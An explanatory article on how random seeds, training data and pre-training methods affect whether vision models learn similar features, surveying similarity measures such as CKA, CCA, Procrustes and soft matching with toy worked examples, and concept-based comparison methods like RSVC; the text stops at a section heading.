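# How random seed, training data and pre-training method affect whether two vision models learn similar features

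## What does it mean for two vision models to have learned similar features?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes something about it, most often which object from a fixed list it shows. Its output depends on its weights, millions of numbers that usually start out random and that training adjusts until the outputs are close to the right answers. Training a network twice from different random starting points gives two different sets of weights but usually almost the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The four copies ranked the correct label first for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test photographs. These similar accuracies don't show whether the networks had learned to respond to the same things in the photographs.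 Researchers have studied that question under several names, including convergent learning, representational similarity and universality.

### From image to activations

These networks are chains of layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Li and colleagues used a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixel values under it by the weights at every position, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. This produces a 55 by 55 map of numbers for each filter, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The second layer applies its filters to those 96 maps and produces 256 maps of 27 by 27. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 maps of 13 by 13. The grid gets coarser through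 the layers, while each number depends on a larger part of the image. The next two layers each hold 4,096 numbers with no spatial layout, and the last layer gives 1,000 scores, one per class.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224. It turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 of them in the common "base" size). Each layer then updates every list in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from the other patches, in proportions that the model computes from the lists, and then a small fully connected network processes each list separately. The list for a patch in one corner can therefore include information from the opposite corner after the first layer's attention step, whereas a first-layer convolutional filter covers only a small window.

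All these intermediate numbers are activations. A unit is a filter together with its map in a convolutional layer, or a single position in the list of activations in other layers. A researcher feeds the network N images and records one layer's activations in a matrix with a row per image and a column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this definition. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

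A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction (a weighted combination of units) responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner workings of the image classifier InceptionV1, describes detectors for edges and curves in early layers and for floppy ears and wheels in later layers. It also describes why single units are sometimes the wrong place to look for features. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no visual property that the three share. To look for the same unit in a second network, a researcher would first have to decide which of these responses to match.

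### Same units, same arrangement, same concepts

In the strictest sense, two networks have learned similar features if they contain the same individual units. To test this, Li and colleagues took a unit in one network and searched the same layer of another for a unit whose activation rises and falls with it over the same images. The test can fail because of seemingly minor differences. If one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, both cover faces, but one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. The test can also match different features, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly, as Olah and colleagues point out.

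Under a looser definition, two networks have learned similar features if they arrange images in the same way, even if their individual units don't match. For example, both might place the wolf nearer to the dog than to the cat, and the jellyfish far from all three. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar every pair of images is within each network, then compares the two resulting tables. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this approach as "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

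The remaining reading compares concepts that a person can look at. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) cut images into patches, collect a layer's activations for them in a matrix A, and approximate A as a product UW. Each row of W is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, and the matching column of U records how strongly each patch expresses it. A person can view the concept by looking at the few patches with the highest values in that column. In their illustration, one concept is the tails of blue jays and another is sky. Both models represent the sky, but the second represents the tails poorly. This reading is the closest to what someone wants from an explanation, but it also requires the most added analysis, because a concept depends on the decomposition as well as on the network. The top patches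 can also mislead, since two concepts may share them and be uncorrelated over all the other patches.

Two networks can match under one of these readings and differ under another, as a toy example shows. The first network has a layer with two units, one for stripes and one for wheels, and we ignore the nonlinearity. It represents a zebra as (1, 0), a plain car as (0, 1) and a striped racing car as (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a second network, which represents the zebra as (0.71, 0.71), the plain car as (0.71, −0.71) and the racing car as (1.41, 0). The distances between images are unchanged, so the arrangement is the same. But no unit in the second network responds to stripes alone. One unit's activation rises with both stripes and wheels, while the other's rises with stripes and falls with wheels. Stripes still correspond to a direction in the second network, since adding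 the two activations and dividing by 1.41 recovers the first network's stripe value.

Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations.

### Why unit 17 need not match unit 17

Comparing column 17 of one matrix with column 17 of the other is close to useless for networks with independent random starts, because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. A layer turns its input z into σ(Wz + b), where W holds the weights, b holds one offset per unit, and σ applies the same nonlinearity to each unit separately. Suppose P is a matrix that puts the units in a new order. If we replace W with PW and b with Pb, the layer outputs Pσ(Wz + b), which is the same activations in the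 new order. If we also replace the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ, that layer receives the same sums as before, because PᵀP is the identity, and so the network computes the same function.

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change a network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, and *Hyper-Representations* (2024) extends the proof to convolutional layers. A layer of N units has N! possible orders. The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer alone allow about 10^150, and Ainsworth and colleagues put the total for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, at 10^55109. (Their upper estimate for the atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.) According to a proposition in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023), if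 the initial weights are independent and follow one distribution within each layer, training is equally likely to end at any reordering of a given solution, so a unit's number within its layer doesn't indicate which feature it has learned.

Mixing units together is a subtler case than reordering them. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if a layer's activations X feed a fully connected layer, multiplying X by any invertible matrix A and the next weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. In the toy case, the next layer can read stripes from the turned axes as easily as from a dedicated stripe unit. But the earlier layer has to produce the mixture through a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, which considerably limits the possible mixtures. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) relates a network's exact symmetries to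 the type of nonlinearity it uses. For common nonlinearities (ReLU, GELU and sigmoid), *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the only such symmetries are reorderings combined with rescalings of single units.

Any fair comparison has to ignore the order of the units. Researchers can choose whether it also ignores mixing between units. They will want to ignore mixing if they care about what information the next layer can access, but not if they want to label individual units.

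### What differs between two training runs

The smallest change that researchers make on purpose is a new seed. Computers draw their "random" numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a given number, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything except the seed: dataset, architecture, optimisation algorithm and settings. The seed then fixes

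- the initial weights,
- the order in which the images arrive, usually reshuffled on every pass through the dataset,
- the augmentations, meaning the random crops and flips that vary each image during training,
- any random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off units at random.

Two training runs with the same random seed may still produce different networks. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, identify one source of this variation as cuDNN, a low-level graphics-card library whose operations return very slightly different results from run to run. A researcher can switch this behaviour off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it with a seed.

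Summers and Dinneen also varied these sources one at a time, with 100 runs each, on a small network and the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points whichever source they varied. Changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can store produced nearly as much variation. Training seems to amplify any difference, however small, which is a decent reason to treat "a new seed" as one change rather than four.

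The larger changes concern what the network learns from. One can keep the recipe and swap the training images or their labels, or one can change the starting weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights. The alternative is to pre-train the network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new images, usually after replacing the final layer because the new task has other classes. Pre-training can use human labels, or it can be self-supervised, with a target computed from the images themselves. DINO and MAE are two self-supervised methods, and swapping one for the other is the last change considered here. For example, Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model and an MAE model, both pre-trained on ImageNet, on NABirds, a dataset of bird photographs. The two models reached roughly equal accuracy.

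The random seed controls less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), a study of text models, isolates two things the seed controlled: the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the data. With images, the seed would also control the augmentations. All the other weights start out identical, and so does the order of the units. The objection to comparing unit 17 in one network with unit 17 in the other is therefore much weaker when both were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

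The difference between seeds is also the baseline for judging the other changes. Two networks trained on different images will differ somewhat even if the choice of images has no effect, because they come from separate runs. The images have a detectable effect only if these networks differ more than two networks trained on the same images with different seeds.

### Why interpretability needs an answer

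Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network responds to and how it produces its outputs, usually by examining one network at a time. A researcher who finds a blue-jay-tail concept in a bird classifier has learned something about that classifier, which may be all they need if the classifier is in use. To make a claim about how networks in general recognise blue jays, they need the concept to reappear after retraining, and preferably also after a change in the data or method.

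The best-known form of the hope that a feature found in one model will also appear in others is the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) It is the last of three claims that they labelled speculative in their essay. Their evidence was two families of features, curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, which they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in models trained on the scene dataset Places365 instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Both families are low-level, close to the first-layer edge filters whose recurrence hardly anyone disputes, so they are weak evidence that detectors for more complex things, such as dog heads or floppy ears, also recur.

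According to Olah and colleagues, the kind of science that interpretability can be depends on how far universality holds. If it holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could survive that second outcome, and they allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

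In 2024, four researchers at MIT proposed a related but bolder hypothesis that increasingly capable models, even models of text and models of images, are converging on one shared representation of the world. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that science looks for universals and that differences between models explain less. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four, thinks they are wrong, objecting that they compared text and image models using pictures and captions designed to contain much the same information.

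Models can also agree simply because the images themselves resemble one another and any reasonable system would pick that up. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests this by scoring how well the dimensions of one model's representation recur across 162 trained vision models. The trained models averaged 0.196, while a representation built from raw pixels scored 0.031, near the level of random noise. Training therefore produces shared structure that the pixels alone do not supply. However, the standard deviation across the trained models was 0.112, more than half the average, so recurrence is uneven and one model could still have many features that another lacks.

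## How is similarity measured, and can the measure change the answer?

The common measures of similarity compare two networks' representations of the same n images. These representations are matrices X (n × p₁) and Y (n × p₂), with each column centered to mean zero. The measures differ in which changes to Y they allow before comparing it with X. Some allow only reordering the units, others allow rotating the axes, and the most permissive allow any mixing and rescaling. More permissive measures give higher similarity, so the choice of measure can decide whether two networks count as alike.

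Toy networks like the earlier pair show how much the answer can depend on the measure. Network A has a stripe unit and a wheel unit, and four images give it the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where a negative number means less than average. Network B is A with its axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the first image becomes (0.71, 0.71). Network C is A with the wheel unit's activations multiplied by 0.1, so it still has a separate unit for each property, but its wheel unit barely varies.

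### Matching units

The strictest measures compare single units. For two columns x and y with their averages subtracted, the correlation is

r = xᵀy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where xᵀy adds up the products image by image and ‖x‖ is the length of the column. It is 1 if the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Li and colleagues paired units by correlation in two ways. Best-partner matching pairs each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in the other, so several units may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each unit its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. In the networks' first layer, the two methods picked the same partner for most units, especially the highly correlated ones. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit.

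Between A and B, the highest correlation any unit reaches is 0.71. For example, A's stripe unit has the column (1, −1, 0, 0) and B's first unit has (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71). The products of their matching entries add up to 1.41, and each column has length 1.41, so the correlation is 1.41 / (1.41 × 1.41) = 0.71. Between A and C, both correlations are 1, because correlation does not depend on a unit's scale.

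One-to-one matching needs layers of equal size. Best-partner matching also works on layers of different sizes, but it inflates the scores of wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023) show this in *Soft Matching Distance* with three networks. Two have three units each and no units in common. The third has six units, which are copies of all the units in the other two. Best-partner matching gives each three-unit network a perfect score with the six-unit network, which wrongly suggests that the three-unit networks match each other.

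Khosla and Williams proposed soft matching instead, which works like a shipping problem. Each unit of X holds 1/p₁ of a load, each unit of Y must receive 1/p₂ of it, and a unit may split its load among several receivers. If Pᵢⱼ is the share that travels from unit i to unit j, the score is the largest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ.

When the layers are the same size, the best plan is a one-to-one matching, and the score is the average correlation between matched units. In the six-unit case, each small network scores 0.5 with the wide one, as expected, since half of the wide network's units have no counterpart.

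### Rotating and mixing units

Procrustes alignment also permits rotations and reflections. It divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (written ‖X‖), so that overall scale drops out. It then looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖.

The squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. The distance between A and B is 0, since rotating B back by 45 degrees reproduces A. The squared distance between A and C is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2, because no rotation can enlarge the wheel unit alone.

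Linear regression goes further and predicts each unit of X from a weighted sum of all the units of Y. The score is the share of X's variance that the best weights W recover:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖².

Both B and C predict A perfectly, since a weight of 10 undoes the shrinkage in C. The score depends on which network is used to predict the other. Any invertible mixing of the predicting network's units leaves the score unchanged, but units with large activations in the predicted network count for more.

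Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows mixing on both sides. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most highly, and records their correlation ρ₁. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average of the ρᵢ, or of their squares. A, B and C are identical under CCA. The variant SVCCA discards the low-variance directions before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the ρᵢ whose directions account for more of the original activations.

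Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all invertible mixing gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many independent units as there are images. This happens because a weighted sum of that many units can reproduce any pattern on those images. Convolutional layers can easily have more units than there are images. AlexNet's first layer produces 290,400 numbers per image if each position counts as a unit, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images in total.

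### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the method by which Kornblith and colleagues compare two networks' tables of image similarities, and it avoids this problem. In the first network's table, XXᵀ, each entry is the dot product of two images' activations, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other network. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula uses the units:

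CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the features doesn't change it, but rescaling a single unit can. For A and B, CKA is 8 / (2.83 × 2.83) = 1. For A and C, XᵀY has 2 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4 + 0.04 = 4.04. The denominator is 2.83 × 2.00, so CKA is 0.71.

| Measure | What it ignores | A and B | A and C |
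|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching (average correlation) | order of units, scale of each unit | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes (squared distance, 0 = identical) | order, rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0 | 0.45 |
| Linear regression (R², predicting A) | any invertible mixing of the predicting units | 1 | 1 |
| CCA (average correlation) | any invertible mixing on either side | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | order, rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.71 |

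Unit matching and CKA therefore rank the two pairs in opposite orders. The correct ranking depends on whether the size of a unit's activations, or the direction of its axis, is part of what a network has learned.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should account for how much a network's activations vary along each direction. In the linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so shrinking the activations tenfold along one direction would change what a later layer learns in training. They also found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which would be unlikely if scale were arbitrary.

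The axes of a network's feature space, which correspond to its individual units, may matter because nonlinearities such as ReLU act on each unit separately. To test this, Khosla and Williams trained small convolutional networks (ResNet20) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, gradually rotated one network's axes towards a random orientation, and computed the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not have changed the score. CKA, CCA and Procrustes cannot detect this effect because their scores stay constant under rotation.

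CKA also depends on how many copies of a feature a network holds. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push raw linear CKA towards zero for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network has ten identical stripe units and one wheel unit, and another has one stripe unit and ten identical wheel units. On the four images above, their CKA is 0.20, even though regression can perfectly predict each network's units from the other's. Soft matching has the same weakness and gives 0.18. Either score would mislead someone who wants to know whether both networks detect wheels.

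### Do the scores track differences that matter?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested similarity measures directly instead of arguing about which transformations they should ignore. To pass, a measure should give a small distance between networks that differ only in seed, and a large distance when a representation loses information that a classifier needs.

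Their seed test used BERT, a text model with 12 layers, and averaged results over five pairs of models trained from different seeds. PWCCA failed the test because it gave a larger distance between the two models' layer 7s than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Changing the seed therefore affected PWCCA more than even a large change in depth. CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

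For the deletion test they removed principal components from a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on what remained, to judge the sentiment of sentences, with 50% as chance and 80% as the accuracy on the intact last layer. PWCCA crossed the threshold after losing about 55% of the components, when accuracy was down to 75%. Procrustes needed about 85%, at an accuracy of 70%. CKA needed 97%, by which time accuracy had dropped to 63%. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA fails to detect changes in all but the top ten principal components. (In this last layer, 97% of 768 leaves about 23.)

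This happens because CKA squares the activations and then squares again, so a direction with a tenth of the spread adds almost nothing to the total. In the toy example, deleting the wheel unit lowers the CKA between A and C only from 0.714 to 0.707, but it lowers the regression fit from 1 to 0.5. CKA therefore barely distinguishes a faint but usable feature from a missing one, and a high CKA is poor evidence that two networks share their rarer features.

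These tests show less about vision models, because the dramatic results come from text. Ding and colleagues compared layers of five image classifiers (ResNet-14) and checked how well each measure's distances ranked the differences in a linear classifier's accuracy on two other image datasets. CKA and Procrustes performed about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.37 for CKA and 0.49 and 0.36 for Procrustes. PWCCA had no score because the layers had more units than there were images. On a harder task, predicting which of 100 ResNet-14 seeds would perform well on corrupted images, CKA and Procrustes had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.06.

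The seed test also assumes that networks from different seeds are similar, which is what a study of seeds needs to find out. Ding and colleagues saw this problem. Among 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, the measure with the most "seed noise", tracked those differences best, with a rank correlation of 0.57, against 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so some of that noise reflected real differences between the models.

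### Repairs

Soft matching forces every unit to be matched, including units that are dead, noisy or peculiar to one network. To address this, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, match only a share s of the units' total weight and leave the rest unmatched. They choose s by plotting the total mismatch under the best matching against the share left out and taking the sharpest bend in the curve.

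Partial matching was tested on artificial data where the correct answer was known. The reference network had 100 units. One candidate contained all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise, while a second candidate had 100 units, of which only 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it forces the noise units to be matched too. Partial matching scored the first candidate higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

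Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For each unit, they generated an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. These images were nearly identical within the best-matched 10% of pairs and plainly different within the worst-matched 10%. The method is therefore useful for finding which units recur, whereas an average over all units would hide the difference between good and poor matches. But leaving out the poor matches raises the average correlation, so a score means little unless the share s is reported with it. Kapoor and colleagues call their way of choosing s a heuristic, and it fails when the curve has no clear bend.

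CKA has a different fault. It can give two networks a high score just because the input images resemble one another. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, took a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and made two scrambled copies by adding large random numbers to every weight. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar first-layer activations whatever the weights are, and this raises the CKA score.

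The correction, deconfounded CKA, computes a third table, K⁰, of similarities between the raw images. It subtracts the best-fitting multiple of K⁰ from each network's table, removes any negative eigenvalues from the remainder so that it is a valid similarity table, and then computes CKA as usual. The scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair now scores higher, as expected.

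The correction helps mostly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks (one trained on ImageNet, the other on CIFAR-10) from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure identified every trained pair, while plain CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both measures failed almost completely, perhaps because subtracting a multiple of K⁰ can no longer remove the relation to the pixels in later layers. The correction also barely improved predictions of accuracy on corrupted images, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

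### The choice of test images

Any two networks share both the pixels and the categories of the images they are tested on. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that when the test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both networks can tell the categories apart. The paper's two parts each won one of the two tracks of a challenge at Re-Align, an ICLR 2026 workshop on comparing representations.

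Each activation matrix can be written as X = M + W, where each row of M is the average activation for that image's category and W holds the image's deviation from that average. The similarity table contains a category part (MMᵀ), a within-category part (WWᵀ) and cross terms. If a test set mixes dogs, cars and furniture, the category part dominates. If that part is three times as large as the rest in each table, and two networks match perfectly in the category part and have nothing in common in the rest, their CKA is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If all the images come from one category, subtracting the average activation removes M and leaves only the within-category part.

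In one track, entrants had to choose the 1,000 images that would make about 141 vision models look least alike. The winning entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026), used only images of dogs and wild canids and lowered the mean CKA across all pairs of models to 0.45. The 72nd-place entry had a mean CKA of 0.61 on the same models, so changing only the images shifted the average score by 0.16.

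That gap combines the effect of categories with the effect of an automatic search, which the winners ran through 6,250 photographs for the combination with the lowest CKA. Their selection also keeps some category structure, although *Dogs aren't Cars* claims that it removes it "entirely". The photographs cover 118 dog breeds, which are separate labels in ImageNet, and the models had learned to tell them apart. A random sample of photographs of a single breed would be a cleaner test.

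The other track fixed the images and asked for the 20 models with the highest mean CKA. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026) reports a search that selected small convolutional networks and designs for mobile phones, although the team had expected vision transformers to win. The selected models scored 0.759, against 0.556 for the organisers' baseline. On the team's own practice images, the small networks scored 0.68 and 0.65 in two versions of the test, while a set of only transformers scored 0.49 and 0.39. The team's explanation is that networks with little capacity have no room for idiosyncratic features, so they learn the features any competent classifier needs.

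If that is right, a high CKA can be a sign of a poor representation as much as a shared one. But the evidence is thin. A set of larger convolutional networks from the same team scored 0.736, not far behind, and nobody varied capacity while holding the architecture fixed. A rival entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* (2026), reached 0.729 with a cluster of related convolutional designs and attributes its score to the similarity of their architectures. Both accounts come from challenge reports that, according to the Re-Align organisers, received only light review, but the algebra behind the category problem doesn't depend on them.

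The number of images also affects CKA. With few images and many units, CKA is high even for noise, because random activations in a large layer make all pairs of images about equally dissimilar, so the two layers' similarity tables look nearly the same. For two layers of p independent random units and n images, CKA is roughly p / (p + n). With 1,000 units, that is about 0.91 on 100 images and 0.09 on 10,000. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) notes that corrected versions of CKA reduce this distortion but do not remove all statistical bias. A raw CKA from a small test set cannot be interpreted without comparing it to the CKA of random activations of the same size.

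Even without noise, a similarity score describes only the images used to compute it. A and C have a CKA of 0.71 on all four images. On the two stripe images alone, it is 1 because the wheel unit is inactive in both networks. On the two wheel images alone, it is also 1 because the shrinkage affects everything equally and CKA ignores overall scale. CKA shows the difference between A and C only when the test set contains both kinds of image. The same problem arises with real datasets. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) examines how far similarity on one dataset carries over to another.

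The choice of measure affects the debate over whether capable models converge on a shared representation. The MIT group's evidence was a trend in neighbour overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses a later reanalysis that calibrated the scores. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but the trend largely disappeared for CKA, which depends on all the distances between items and not just the shortest. The reanalysis concluded that larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the items overall. *From Plato to Aristotle* adds that the difference between the two measures may depend partly on the calibration, which took the maximum score over layers.

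## How can two models be compared concept by concept?

A single similarity score doesn't show which features two models share. Two bird classifiers with a CKA of 0.8 could differ in how they represent tails, backgrounds or something no person would recognise. Concept-based methods split each model's activations into a few parts that people can look at, then score those parts one at a time.

### Splitting activations into concepts

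Most of these methods use dictionary learning, which chooses U and W in the earlier approximation A ≈ UW to minimize the error ‖A − UW‖². The k rows of W are the concepts, and the entries of U are their coefficients in each patch.

Suppose a layer has three units, the tail concept is the direction (1, 2, 0) and the sky concept is (0, 1, 3). A patch with a tail coefficient of 0.5 and a sky coefficient of 1 has the activations 0.5 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (0.5, 2, 3). Each concept contributes half of the middle unit's activation.

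Different sets of concepts can reconstruct the activations with the same error. For any invertible k × k matrix R, the product (UR)(R⁻¹W) equals UW, so the mixed concepts in R⁻¹W fit the activations exactly as well as the original concepts in W. Each dictionary-learning method adds its own restrictions, which rule out many of these alternatives, so two methods can extract different concepts from the same activations.

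Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of U and W to be zero or positive. Concepts can therefore add together but not cancel each other out, which favours concepts that correspond to parts of a scene. *CRAFT* (2022), a widely used extraction method, applies NMF to a network's activations for random crops of images. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the activations. NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU, because their outputs are never negative. Transformer activations can be positive or negative, so researchers often use semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in W but not in U.

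A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on a different restriction, which is that only a few concepts may be active at a time. It is a small network with two parts. In the form that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives, with the letters changed slightly, an encoder turns an activation vector x into coefficients z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Eᵀ(x − b₀) + b) and x̂ = Dz + b₀.

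E, b and b₀ are learned weights and offsets, σ is a nonlinearity, and the columns of D are the concepts. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero. Since few concepts are active at once, the dictionary can have far more concepts than the layer has dimensions. *ConceptScope* (2025) mentions SAEs with 16 or 32 times as many. It applies an SAE to CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. This model represents each image patch with 1,024 numbers, so a factor of 16 would give 16,384 concepts.

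A good dictionary reproduces the activations closely and uses few concepts for each input. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) treats these as two goals to balance, since a stricter limit on active concepts usually makes the reproduction less accurate. An SAE also starts from its own random weights, so two sets of concepts may differ partly because of the SAE's seed.

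### From patches to a similarity score

RSVC, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, builds on CRAFT and compares two models one class at a time. For the class "barbell", for example, it starts with 100 images that the first model classifies as barbells. Some of these may be misclassified, so the concepts can also help explain the model's mistakes. RSVC resizes each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts out 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels, because a patch is more likely than a whole image to contain a single concept. It then enlarges each patch to the model's input size and records the activations. The networks were trained with random crops, so the enlarged patches are similar to their training inputs.

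Each patch becomes one row of A. For a ResNet, RSVC averages each unit's map over all positions. For a vision transformer, it takes the class token, an extra list of numbers that the model processes along with the patches and uses for its final prediction. RSVC then uses NMF or semi-NMF to extract ten concepts from the 1,600 rows. It repeats the procedure for the second model, using the images that the second model classifies as barbells.

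Each model now has ten concepts, but the two models' coefficients were computed on different images. RSVC pools the two sets of images, runs both models on all of them and recomputes the coefficients with each model's W fixed. The resulting matrices, U₁ and U₂, cover the same patches.

The next step tests whether the second model's activations contain the first model's concept. Let u be the column of U₁ for that concept. RSVC looks for weights w on the second model's units that minimise

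(1/n) ‖A₂w − u‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ is 0.1. This is lasso regression, and the second term sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the prediction draws on only some of the units. Without it, the regression could easily overfit, since the training data ranges from 80 to 3,200 patches per class and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. Kondapaneni and colleagues fit five such regressions on different parts of the data and average their weights. They then predict the coefficients for patches from held-out images.

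The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real coefficients on those held-out patches. Suppose four patches have real coefficients of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the regression predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Both lists average 0.45. Subtracting the average leaves (0.45, 0.35, −0.35, −0.45) and (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05). The products of matching entries add up to 0.08, and the two vectors have lengths 0.806 and 0.1, so the correlation is 0.08 / (0.806 × 0.1) = 0.99.

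The correlation is 0.99 even though the predictions vary far too little, because correlation ignores scale. R², which counts the full size of every error, would be only 0.23. Ignoring scale makes sense here because the lasso penalty pulls predictions towards the average, and a score that counted this as error would partly measure the penalty. But the high correlation then means only that the predictions rise and fall with the concept. Substituting them for the real coefficients could still change what the first model predicts.

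RSVC compares the models in both directions, because one model's activations may predict the other's concepts better than the reverse. It also predicts each model's concepts from that model's own activations. This same-model score is below 1 because the ten concepts only approximate the activations. It was clearly higher than the cross-model score in Kondapaneni and colleagues' comparisons, but some important concepts in vision transformers were hard to predict even from the same model's activations. A cross-model score of 0.6 suggests a missing concept if the same-model score is 0.95, but is only weak evidence of one if the same-model score is 0.65.

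### Which mismatches matter

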